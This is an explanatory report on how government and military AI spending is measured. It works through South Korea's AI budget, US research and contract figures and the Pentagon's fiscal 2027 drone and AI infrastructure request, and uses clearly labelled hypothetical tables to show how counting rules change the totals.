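# Measuring government investment in frontier AI and military AI spending

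## What counts as government spending on AI

Governments pay for artificial intelligence by funding university research, running military programmes, buying software, building computing centres, lending to companies and sometimes taking shares in them. Separate ministries record this spending, mostly under headings older than the current technology, and almost no government adds it up. South Korea comes closest to doing so. Its National AI Strategy Committee released a government-wide AI budget of 9.9 trillion won for 2026, broken down by ministry, according to the technology news site Digital Today. The Korea Times (2026) put that at $6.7 billion. Elsewhere, anyone who wants a total has to estimate it from partial records.

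Published figures for US government spending on AI range from about $3 billion to over $90 billion. The low figure is the $2.8 billion the president requested for AI research in fiscal 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress. The high figure comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which is based on 1,743 federal contracts with AI in their descriptions. Agencies could order up to $91.8 billion under those contracts but had so far committed only $7.2 billion.

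All of these figures can be right, because they measure different things. The $2.8 billion is what the executive wanted to spend on research in one year. The $91.8 billion is the most that contracts signed over two and a half years could cost, and nearly all of it is military.

### Frontier AI, military AI and autonomous systems

Statisticians have not agreed on what counts as AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets many statistical standards, noted in 2026 that AI investment still had no standard definition as a separate asset category. The discussion below relies mainly on three narrower terms.

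Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the computing, data and staff needed to train them. A model leaves this category when better ones arrive, so a government programme can drop out of it without any change in its budget. Military AI means AI developed, bought or run for armed forces, whether as a separate programme or as part of a weapon or command system. Autonomous systems are drones and other machines that act with little or no human piloting.

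Military AI and frontier AI partly overlap. An army that rents a leading chatbot for staff work is paying for both. The image recogniser in a cheap attack drone is military AI, but probably far from the frontier. Budgets often count the whole drone as AI spending, even though its airframe, battery and warhead are not AI.

The largest recent American request shows how much the total depends on what counts as AI spending. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, requests $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Drones account for $53.6 billion of that, of which only $4.5 billion would go to the software and control layers that let machines work together. The rest of the drone money would pay for vehicles, defences against enemy drones, supply sites and trained people. The lines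 labelled as AI are $46 billion for computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a largely classified "deterrence" effort and $0.5 billion for a set of priority projects. The request therefore includes $48.9 billion for military AI if only those lines count, $53.4 billion if the drone software is added, and $102.5 billion if everything under the heading counts.

### The choices behind a figure

Estimates of government spending on AI depend on whose money they include. A central government's budget usually leaves out what provinces and cities spend from their own revenue and what state-owned companies invest. This omission probably matters little for some countries but seriously distorts estimates for China, where local governments and state firms carry out much of industrial policy. Estimates also need to separate public from private money. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, which summarizes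 a method the OECD developed with the European Commission, gives €257 billion of AI investment in the European Union in 2023, of which governments supplied €69 billion. Quoting the total as public spending would overstate it almost fourfold. Investment funds are harder to classify because governments may get some of their money back. South Korea's 2026 plans, for example, put 500 billion won into two such funds for AI companies.

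Estimates also depend on which kinds of spending are counted. A tally of research grants leaves out the computers that a tax office buys, and a tally of contracts leaves out the salaries of the government's own engineers. The OECD and the Commission counted spending very broadly, including the pay of computing specialists and university teachers. According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, skills make up 41% of European AI investment in their estimate, data and equipment 37%, research and development 13%, and other intellectual property 9%. The European Union had earlier set a target of €20 billion of AI investment a year by 2030, and the new method gave nearly thirteen times that amount for 2023. The OECD treats the target as largely met, but whoever set it probably had a much narrower range of spending in mind, which would explain most of the gap.

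Mixed programmes are even harder to count, because few projects are purely AI and analysts or agencies must decide what fraction of a data archive or a robotics laboratory to include. American research agencies separately report $1,834 million for programmes mainly about AI and $989 million for the AI part of programmes with another main purpose. Over a third of the $2.8 billion total therefore depends on the agencies' own estimates of how much of a programme is AI. They proposed $278.7 million of research in robotics and autonomous systems for 2026 and counted $26.3 million of it, about 9%, as AI. The Pentagon requested money for drones and AI together without estimating what fraction of the drone spending was for AI, so two US government documents published a month apart follow nearly opposite conventions.

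Some budgets don't separate AI from other spending. Japan's government, for example, planned a combined 1,239 billion yen for AI and semiconductors in fiscal 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget*. In such cases, analysts can use an AI intensity coefficient, an estimated fraction of a wider spending category that they count as AI. For computer hardware, the OECD and the Commission multiply total spending by the share of computing and communications patents that concern AI. Their European total ranges from €220 billion to €294 billion, depending on the assumptions.

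Reported AI spending can also rise because ministries relabel existing work as AI. South Korea's AI budget tripled from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. Some of that growth is surely new money, but once the AI label attracts funds, ministries have a reason to apply it to things they were already doing. It is hard to say how much of the increase comes from relabeling without comparing the two years project by project.

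Frontier AI almost never gets its own budget line. South Korea is again the partial exception, since its 2026 budget listed some projects on language models and AI agents separately for the first time. The four that Digital Today named add up to 120.7 billion won, or about 1.2% of the AI budget. The science ministry also received 2.1 trillion won for high-performance computing, which could be used to train large models or to run weather forecasts and analyze hospital scans. Depending on that use, the share of the AI budget that goes to large models could be near 1% or above 20%. Under the definition above, a national model that trails the leading ones mostly doesn't count as frontier AI.

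### The stages of public money

Even when there is agreement on what counts as AI spending, a programme has several figures because public money passes through several stages. The American sequence is the best documented. The US federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

The first stage is the budget request, in which the executive asks the legislature for funds that it cannot yet spend. Authorisation usually comes next. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress, describes an authorisation act as a law that sets up or continues a programme and fixes its terms. The act often names a sum that Congress may appropriate later, and people often mistake that sum for funding. An appropriation is the law that lets an agency commit money for a stated purpose. If Congress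 is late in passing it, a continuing resolution temporarily funds agencies, typically at the previous year's level.

An agency with an appropriation can take on an obligation, a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed order under a contract. The outlay occurs when the Treasury pays, which can be months or years later. Congress also sets how long an agency has to commit the money, and the GAO (2005), the federal audit office, distinguishes one-year, multiple-year and no-year authority. Money the agency doesn't commit in time lapses.

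Official labels do not always make clear which budget stage a figure comes from. In the research supplement, the 2024 column is labeled "actual", which means the final amount Congress made available, not the amount paid out. The 2025 column shows enacted appropriations, and the 2026 column shows the president's request. Anyone looking for a trend across the columns is therefore comparing different stages. Amounts can also grow from one stage to the next. The National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to invest more in high-priority computing research than the president requested, because they fund more proposals than planned.

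American budgets also separate discretionary from mandatory funding. Discretionary money comes from the yearly appropriations acts, which have traditionally funded almost all defence spending. Mandatory money comes from other laws and mostly pays for pensions and health care, but Congress has recently used it for weapons too, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. One such law gave the military $151.5 billion, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

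For fiscal 2027 the administration tried the same route again. It asked for $1.1 trillion of discretionary money for the Pentagon and $350 billion of mandatory money, which includes the whole $102.5 billion for drones and AI. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the two parts go through different committees and need different majorities. Despite its name, the mandatory money is not certain to arrive. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on 5 December 2026 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that the reconciliation bill that would provide it was probably no longer viable.

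Congress may still provide some of the money through ordinary appropriations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises a draft bill in which senators moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request there. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. This bill is not law either, so as of early December 2026 the biggest AI figure in American budget documents is still a request. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reports that Representative Joe Courtney expected Congress to extend its stopgap funding into March 2027.

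### One invented programme, seven figures

Suppose a government announces a five-year, $10 billion programme to build a computing centre where its army will train AI models. The programme and its figures are invented. The first year's records might look like this.

| Stage in year one | Figure | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | $10.0 billion | The government adds up all five planned years |
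| Request | $3.0 billion | The executive asks for the first year's share |
| Authorisation | $3.2 billion | Legislators like the idea and permit slightly more |
| Appropriation | $2.4 billion | Legislators provide less, and give the army two years to commit it |
| Contract ceiling | $7.0 billion | The army signs a contract that allows orders up to this sum over several years |
| Obligation | $1.5 billion | The army places its first firm orders |
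| Outlay | $0.4 billion | Suppliers deliver late, so the treasury has paid few bills by the year's end |

A journalist could cite any of the seven figures for the first year without making anything up, and the largest is 25 times the smallest. The contract ceiling is unlike the other six because it commits the army only to what it orders. It is well above the appropriation because it allows for money that legislators have yet to provide.

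The army carries $0.9 billion of uncommitted money into the second year, along with $1.1 billion that it owes on orders already placed. If legislators appropriate another $1 billion for the second year, the army can place up to $1.9 billion of orders in that year. Adding the first year's appropriation to the second year's obligations would therefore count up to $0.9 billion twice. Tracking a programme over time requires measuring it at the same stage each year.

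The earlier choices about what to count also affect the total. If a quarter of the first year's payments went to land, buildings and power lines, an analyst who counts only chips and software would record $0.3 billion of AI spending, and one who counts only research might record nothing.

### Yearly flows and multi-year totals

The invented announcement mixes up flows and multi-year totals, as real ones often do. A flow is an amount of money over a set period, usually a year. A multi-year total is the sum for several years, sometimes with the number of years left unstated.

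The contracts that Denford and colleagues collected took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Spread evenly over that period, the $7.2 billion agencies committed would come to a little under $3 billion a year. That is close to the $2.8 billion research request, but mostly by coincidence, since the research figure includes grants and the contract figure includes ordinary software purchases. The $91.8 billion can't be converted to a yearly amount in the same way because it is a ceiling that isn't tied to any year. Agencies may order the rest over a decade or never.

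The Pentagon's drone request has a similar problem. The $53.6 billion is listed in the fiscal 2027 column, but the text beside it describes a multi-year investment. If Congress had granted it all and the Pentagon had spent it evenly over four years, annual spending would have been $13.4 billion.

Political pledges tend to be looser than budgets about what they count. In a policy paper on South Korea, OpenAI (2025) reported that the government had pledged 150 trillion won of AI investment during its term. Spread over five years, that is 30 trillion won a year, about three times the 2026 AI budget. Either spending rises steeply later in the term, or the pledge includes money that never passes through ministry budgets, or both.

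### Three denominators

Analysts usually judge whether a sum is large by dividing it by a broader total. Dividing by total government spending shows how AI ranks among everything a state does. Based on the ministry figures in Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026), South Korea's proposed AI budget for 2027 works out at about 16.5 trillion won, or 2% of all government spending. Dividing by military spending shows how far armed forces are shifting towards the technology. The Pentagon's request is 7% of its $1.45 trillion budget proposal if the drones are included, and 3.4% if only the lines labelled as AI are counted. Dividing by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces in a given period, allows comparison between countries of different sizes. American senators used this measure in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory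 Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* to argue that a defence budget of 3.22% of GDP was still low.

The numerator and denominator of an AI spending share should come from the same year and the same budget stage. Dividing a five-year pledge by one year's outlays gives a percentage that is several times too high.

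## AI in the United States military budget

The Department of War's fiscal 2027 request is well suited to applying these distinctions because the department published the individual budget lines behind its largest AI figures. It requested $1,450 billion in total. The mandatory part of the request has eight sections, and "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", at $102.5 billion, is the second largest, after the defence industrial base. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had provided none of the mandatory money.

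### What the $102.5 billion would buy

The table that the Department of War attached to its mandatory request splits the section into six budget lines.

| Purpose | Budget line | Type of money | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Research and development | $53.6 billion |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Major equipment, Office of the Secretary | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
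| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| AI-enabled deterrence | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | Research and development | $2.4 billion |
| Pace-setting projects | Alpha-1 Development Activities | Research and development | $0.5 billion |

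Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's campaign to buy cheap drones in large numbers, is a single budget line under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office the Pentagon created in late 2025 to coordinate its work on autonomous systems. The largest part of the programme, $16.9 billion (31%), would buy drones for use in the air, on land, and on and under the water. Another $14.4 billion (27%) would pay for defences against enemy drones, including interceptors and protection for more than 250 sites. Logistics would take $13.5 billion (25%), including leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport. Training and staffing the units that operate the drones would take $4.3 billion (8%).

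The remaining 8.4% is the $4.5 billion for software and control layers, which includes tests on real hardware. The $16.9 billion also includes the cost of software built into drones that can recognise targets. The true software share could therefore be higher or lower than 8.4%, but most of the programme is clearly for physical equipment and the people and places that support it.

The Pentagon nevertheless classes the entire $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance as research and development. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the Pentagon's whole request for research, development and testing at $343.7 billion, so Drone Dominance alone makes up 16% of it. Anyone who uses that total to track AI research would therefore include spending that isn't research, such as the lease on a drone depot.

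Sovereign AI infrastructure mostly means computing centres that the government owns. The Pentagon currently buys separate clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, as each need arises. It considers this inefficient and too expensive to continue. It wants large secure data centres, regional centres near its military commands, and container-sized computers for the field.

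DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the $29.5 billion line would pay for data centres hardened and cleared for highly classified work, and for the first GPUs and supercomputers to go in them. These buildings are not listed under military construction. The mandatory request has only $407 million for defence-wide construction, and the department assigned all of it to missile and homeland defence.

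The department doesn't itemise the $12.3 billion of operating money, so it is harder to tell what it would buy. Operation and maintenance accounts usually pay for services, power and support staff. Some of the money would probably go on renting commercial computing, which the department plans to use when its own centres are full.

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) describes the infrastructure as an asset for the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that it would support AI across the federal government. Counting all $46 billion as military AI therefore overstates the military's share, though nobody has published a breakdown by user.

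This is also the part of the request closest to frontier AI. The Pentagon already gives its staff access to commercial frontier models through its GenAI.mil platform, and its plans for the new centres include a "strategic training core". It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the Pentagon would train general-purpose models from scratch there or mostly adapt and run models that companies have built. The centres would count as frontier AI by any definition if they trained a leading model, but much less of the money would count if they ran older models for routine supply work.

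The two small lines are $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence and $0.5 billion for pace-setting projects. Almost everything about the deterrence line is classified. The money for pace-setting projects would go to fairly ordinary office and factory uses, such as drafting intelligence reports and planning maintenance, along with cyber operations.

### Why the published figures differ

News reports and law firms' summaries of this one request give AI totals of $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion, $46 billion and $58.5 billion. All four figures come from Pentagon documents.

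The smallest figure, $4.2 billion, comes from the only one of the six budget lines with "artificial intelligence" in its title. It is 9% of the programme's cost, though Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* treats it as the whole. The other $41.8 billion is in lines with titles like "Major Equipment", which a search for AI would miss.

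DefenseScoop calls the $29.5 billion the AI Arsenal initiative, but the department's overview book uses that name for the full $46 billion, so figures for the AI Arsenal can differ by $16.5 billion. DefenseScoop also reports that the initiative's money would help to establish a new National Security Investment Fund. The line-item table lists a separate $1 billion for the fund under the defence industrial base, but the fund shares a budget line with the data centres, which is probably how it became linked to the initiative.

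The $58.5 billion covers the whole department and includes money outside the mandatory request. The overview book introduces it as a figure for AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all its forces. Two chapters later the same book calls the whole sum an investment in AI and treats command and control as one part of it. MeriTalk kept the longer description, which is the safer one. The department lists four parts:

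- $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal
- $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and work
- $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network
- $2.2 billion for AI research

These add up to $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion unexplained. It is also unclear whether the total includes the $2.9 billion of mandatory money for deterrence and pace-setting projects. The AI and command systems in the ordinary discretionary budget come to $9.6 billion if it does and $12.5 billion if it doesn't.

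Drone spending figures are also easy to misread. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* reports a request of nearly $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, gives the exact figure as $54.6 billion and describes it as nearly 15% of the reconciliation money. That share is roughly right, since $54.6 billion is 15.6% of $350 billion, but it is only 3.8% of the whole Pentagon request. The article puts the group's previous budget at $225 million and calculates an increase of over 24,000%, but this compares one year's budget with a request that the Pentagon describes as a multi-year investment.

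Only $53.6 billion of the group's money appears in the mandatory request. The remaining $1 billion or so is probably discretionary, because it matches what House appropriators later gave the group. The Senate Appropriations Committee calls the group the Defense Autonomous Working Group, and The Cipher Brief calls it the Departmental Autonomous Warfighting Group.

Across the department, the overview book lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against them. These figures already include $39.2 billion and $14.4 billion of Drone Dominance money, respectively, so adding Drone Dominance to them would count $53.6 billion twice. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of briefing slides, reaches "over $74B" by adding $20.6 billion for *other* autonomous systems to Drone Dominance. Although both documents come from the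 same office, $20.6 billion is therefore the figure for defences against autonomous systems in the book and for other autonomous systems in the slides. The totals hardly differ, at $74.2 billion in the slides and $74.6 billion in the book.

| Figure | What it covers | Share of the $1,450 billion request |
|---|---|---|
| $4.2 billion | One procurement line for AI infrastructure | 0.3% |
| $29.5 billion | Data centres and their first computers | 2.0% |
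| $46.0 billion | All sovereign AI infrastructure | 3.2% |
| $48.9 billion | All mandatory lines for AI, without drones | 3.4% |
| $53.6 billion | Drone Dominance | 3.7% |
| $54.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | 3.8% |
| $58.5 billion | AI and command systems, whole department | 4.0% |
| $74.6 billion | Drones and defences against them, whole department | 5.1% |
| $102.5 billion | Mandatory section for AI and autonomy | 7.1% |

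The share for AI without drones is between 3.4% and about 4%. The 7.1% figure includes every container and interceptor in Drone Dominance, but it leaves out what the department requested for AI and drones through ordinary appropriations. Adding the two department-wide figures gives about $133 billion, or 9% of the request. That total may count some projects twice, and it excludes AI inside weapons that the Pentagon lists under other headings.

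Excluding mandatory funding, the budget request includes $9.6 billion to $12.5 billion for AI and command systems, about $14.8 billion for drones and other autonomous systems, and about $6.2 billion for defences against drones. Together these make up roughly 3% of the $1,100 billion discretionary request.

### Fiscal 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon had successfully relied on reconciliation once before. Federal News Network's *DoD's $961 billion budget hinges on one-time reconciliation bill* (2025) reports that the department's fiscal 2026 request combined $848.3 billion in ordinary funding with $113.3 billion from a bill that Congress had yet to pass. Officials didn't tell reporters what they would do if the bill failed. Congress passed it, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Details Plan To Increase Reconciliation Spending To Over $150 Billion* reports that the department then decided to use more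 than $150 billion of the bill's funding in fiscal 2026, partly to expand drone manufacturing.

According to the overview book, the department's total rose from $861.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in 2026. Its discretionary money grew by only $9 billion, and the rest of the increase came from the reconciliation law. The department planned to use all $153.3 billion it expected from that law in those two years, which left none to allocate in fiscal 2027. If Congress only repeated its 2026 discretionary appropriations, the department's new money would fall by 15%.

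There is less data on AI itself. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. In June 2025, officials said the 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. There is no matching total for what Congress enacted in either year, because it appropriates money by budget line and few lines are purely for AI. Some individual lines are clear. For example, Defence Blog found that the $4.2 billion procurement line for AI infrastructure had no money in 2025 or 2026.

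The 2025 figure is a poor baseline for the $58.5 billion, which includes data centres and command systems. The requests for autonomous systems are more informative to compare. The 2027 request of $54.0 billion is four times the 2026 request, but without Drone Dominance it is $14.8 billion, only about 10% more than the 2026 request. If the two requests cover similar programmes, nearly all of the growth depended on a second reconciliation bill.

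Early research wasn't part of the boom either. The department's science and technology budget, which pays for basic and applied research and early demonstrations in every field, rose from $18.7 billion in fiscal 2025 to $27.8 billion in 2026, helped by reconciliation money. For 2027 the department requested $25.7 billion.

### The dispute over reconciliation

Pentagon officials argued that mandatory funding gave them more flexibility for large, one-time investments. In 2025 a senior defence official told reporters that it would reach programmes sooner than ordinary appropriations and give companies more reason to expand. It was also politically attractive because Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes.

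Some of the strongest objections came from Republicans who write the yearly spending bills. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" and thought that anything the military buys every year belonged in the yearly bills. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, told a hearing in June that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". Democrats had already complained about oversight during the 2025 debate, when Representative Chrissy Houlahan called that year's bill a "slush fund".

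The appropriators' argument is more convincing for drones than for data centres. Attack drones are a kind of ammunition, so an army that uses them has to keep buying more, and a factory that expands to fill a one-time order may have no work afterwards. A data centre is closer to a one-time purchase, but it still needs power and staff, and new chips every few years. More than a quarter of the AI infrastructure request was for operating costs.

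Congress's bills provided much less money for drones than the Pentagon wanted. MeriTalk reports that in June the House committee approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group and another $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates defences against small drones. In July the full House passed a blueprint for another reconciliation bill, but Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that it allowed only $60 billion for defence. That was about a sixth of what the administration wanted, and less than the AI and drone section alone.

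The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, released in November, would provide more money. It included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, of which the committee described $3 billion as additional money for the autonomous warfare group and $2 billion as additional money for the task force. If the $3 billion is added to the roughly $1 billion in the discretionary request, the group would get about $4 billion, or 7% of the $54.6 billion. The committee also spread the drone money across the military services, so it will be harder to find under one heading in later budgets.

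The published summaries do not show that senators moved the $46 billion for AI infrastructure into the ordinary budget. MeriTalk names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities they did move, but does not list AI computing. Munitions appear to take the largest share of the $69 billion moved. The full bill could still contain smaller sums for AI computing.

Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reports that in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to keep seeking the larger sum whatever happened in the midterm elections. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, so from January Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill alone. On 23 November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress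 was out of time for reconciliation and the final defence total would probably be closer to $1 trillion.

In the meantime the Pentagon is running on a stopgap law. President Trump signed it on 2 September and it lasts until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. By the end of November the House had passed three of the 12 yearly spending bills and the Senate none. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, explains that the stopgap largely holds funding at fiscal 2026 levels. Such laws also normally stop the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates unless Congress grants an exemption. That would seriously hinder AI infrastructure that has no earlier budget to continue, and a drone programme meant to grow from millions of dollars to billions.

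The White House has requested exemptions for the next stopgap funding bill. IBTimes UK lists $5 billion for missile defence and over $21 billion for submarines, and Defense Daily adds munitions and a new battleship. Neither outlet lists AI computing or Drone Dominance among the exemptions, although the administration has also requested help for other military programmes.

In early December the president was still insisting on the full $1.5 trillion for national defence, which includes some spending outside the Pentagon, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reports that Vought conceded on 5 December that reconciliation had probably failed, but still hoped to reach that total through "different vehicles". Representative Courtney said the same day that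 exemptions in the next stopgap would let defence spending rise above its 2026 level, according to Defense Daily.

If Congress doesn't provide new money, the Pentagon could shift some from other programmes. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone purchases. Smith's account of the speech covers drones and other autonomous systems but mentions no similar plan for the data centres. The Pentagon is also going ahead with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which it hopes to establish by October 2027, although support in Congress looks weak.

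## AI hidden inside weapons programmes and secret budgets

Armed forces often buy AI as part of something else. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit of AI in weapon systems, reports that the US Navy has invested in AI to improve the targeting of its Naval Strike Missile and Mark 48 torpedo. Someone reading the budget couldn't tell from either weapon's name that AI is involved. A Pentagon official told the auditors that AI is usually one part of a programme, and that budget documents don't separate its cost from the rest.

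One AI tool can also draw on several budgets. Scarlet Dragon, an Army system for recognising targets, got roughly 70% of its money from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with AI. The other 30% came from an Army radio programme. An analyst searching the budget for AI would probably find the Maven money and miss the rest.

Pentagon rules require offices to report AI projects as part of their information technology budgets. However, another 2022 audit, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, found that the rules exempted most technology embedded in weapon systems because it could not easily be identified in the budget.

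Budget titles can also suggest cuts that may not have happened. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a list of every unclassified research line, has three Army lines with "Artificial Intelligence" in their names. Together they have $68.2 million for fiscal 2026 and nothing in the 2027 request. The list gives no reason. The Army may have ended the work or moved it into lines with other names.

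### Staff, cloud services and data

AI also needs people, rented computing and data, which armed forces mostly pay for out of their operating budgets. For example, somebody must collect and label many images to train software that detects enemy submarines. In a budget, that work may look like ordinary data management.

Cloud spending is hard to split into AI and non-AI because the same service can store personnel files and train a model. C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon doesn't know how much it is spending on AI* (2018) reports that when journalists asked Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, for the AI total, he replied that they had to start with cloud spending.

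Pay for AI staff is also hard to isolate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department later planned to label AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish the wider effort by March 2027, but said it needed more money to do so. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update.

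GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that companies sometimes introduced AI to federal agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Agencies also bought AI as a continuing service. A renewed software subscription could therefore add AI without any change in the budget line.

### The Pentagon's inventory

In December 2020 Congress told the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to list all of the department's AI activities within 120 days, with the budget line and the current and planned funding for each. The centre delivered its list in April 2021, and the 2022 audits are the main public source on its contents.

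The centre searched unclassified budget documents for research and procurement. It sorted the results into core AI, AI-enabled and AI-enabling activities, as a national commission on AI had recommended. The Pentagon considers the exact definitions and search method sensitive, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. The auditors also surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI among them.

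The list had 685 entries:

| Part of the Pentagon | Research | Procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The president's information technology budget included only 135 of the 685 activities, leaving out four-fifths of them. The auditors could clearly link AI projects to 17 of the Pentagon's 88 major weapon systems. That is probably an undercount, because they compared project titles with weapon names and would have missed any project with a generic title.

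The table doesn't show which service spends most on AI, since an entry could be a small study or a large programme. The Air Force's low count may also partly reflect secrecy, because the inventory left out all classified work and the Department of the Air Force has most of the Pentagon's classified funding.

The inventory also left out activities funded from operation and maintenance accounts, including the Joint AI Center's own operating budget. The centre said the documents for these activities, like those for classified ones, were not fully machine-readable. It could not estimate how many activities were missing.

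Although Congress had asked for funding figures, the inventory didn't include a spending total. The Pentagon did publish a fiscal 2022 budget request of $874 million for AI, up from $841 million a year earlier, but an official at the centre said these figures didn't cover all of the Pentagon's AI investments.

GAO made seven recommendations, including that the Pentagon write a full plan for completing the inventory and its budget data. GAO now lists six as implemented. The remaining one is that the Pentagon define who is responsible for what when its organisations work together on AI.

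After the White House budget office asked how the Pentagon would track AI investments, the Pentagon produced a plan with a timetable. The recommendation on the inventory counts as implemented because of that plan, not because the inventory is finished. The Joint AI Center had hoped to meet the remaining requirements by August 2022, but the Pentagon has still not published a total that covers weapons, running costs and secret work.

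The public may now know less about the Pentagon's AI projects than it did in 2021. The auditors chose the Pentagon cases for their April 2026 report from a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. The 2021 list had 685 projects, but the two lists may group projects differently, so the lower number is weak evidence that the Pentagon has less AI.

### Three ways to count one drone purchase

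Even with complete records, an analyst would have to decide how much of a weapon's cost to count as AI spending. There are three common-sense rules for doing this. The whole-programme rule counts everything spent on a programme that uses AI. The component rule counts only the parts that make the AI work. The extra-cost rule counts the difference between what the buyer paid and what the same equipment would have cost without AI.

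In a hypothetical example, an army pays $100 million for 2,000 attack drones that can recognise targets and steer themselves towards them if the enemy jams their radio link. Without AI, the drones would need a stronger radio link but could use cheaper cameras.

| Item | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes, motors and batteries | $45 million | $45 million |
| Warheads | $15 million | $15 million |
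| Cameras | $8 million | $5 million |
| Radio links | $8 million | $13 million |
| AI chips | $6 million | none |
| Target-recognition software | $8 million | none |
| Spares and delivery | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $100 million | $88 million |

The army has spent $100 million on AI under the whole-programme rule, $14 million under the component rule and $12 million under the extra-cost rule. The last two differ because the extra-cost rule includes the better cameras and subtracts the saving on radios.

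Now suppose the army also spends $6 million from its operating budget on collecting and labelling images to train the software. An analyst who knows about this money would add it under every rule, for totals of $106 million, $20 million and $18 million. The component figure rises by 43% and the whole-programme figure by only 6%, so leaving out the data work distorts the narrower count much more.

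The extra-cost rule can give a negative number. If the AI adds $18 million to the cost of the drones but saves $20 million on training pilots because one soldier can supervise several drones, the army's net spending on AI is minus $2 million. That figure would help a general decide whether to buy the AI version, but it doesn't show how much money is going to AI suppliers.

The component rule best fits this report's definition of military AI because it leaves out warheads and batteries, but it requires a cost breakdown that usually only the supplier and the buyer have. The extra-cost rule requires a price for a weapon that may never have existed. Outsiders therefore tend to use the whole-programme rule, which needs only a published budget and a judgement about which programmes involve AI.

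GovWin, which sells information about government contracts, found in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* that the Pentagon had requested $20.9 billion for AI-related programmes in fiscal 2025. It counted the full cost of each programme, even if AI was only one of several technologies in it. The Pentagon's own AI figure for that year was $1.8 billion.

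Trends in whole-programme totals are also hard to interpret. GovWin's figure for 2025 is $2.4 billion below the amount enacted for 2023, but the drop could reflect cuts to the programmes' engines or radars rather than to their AI. The 2025 figure is also a request, so it is not directly comparable with enacted funding.

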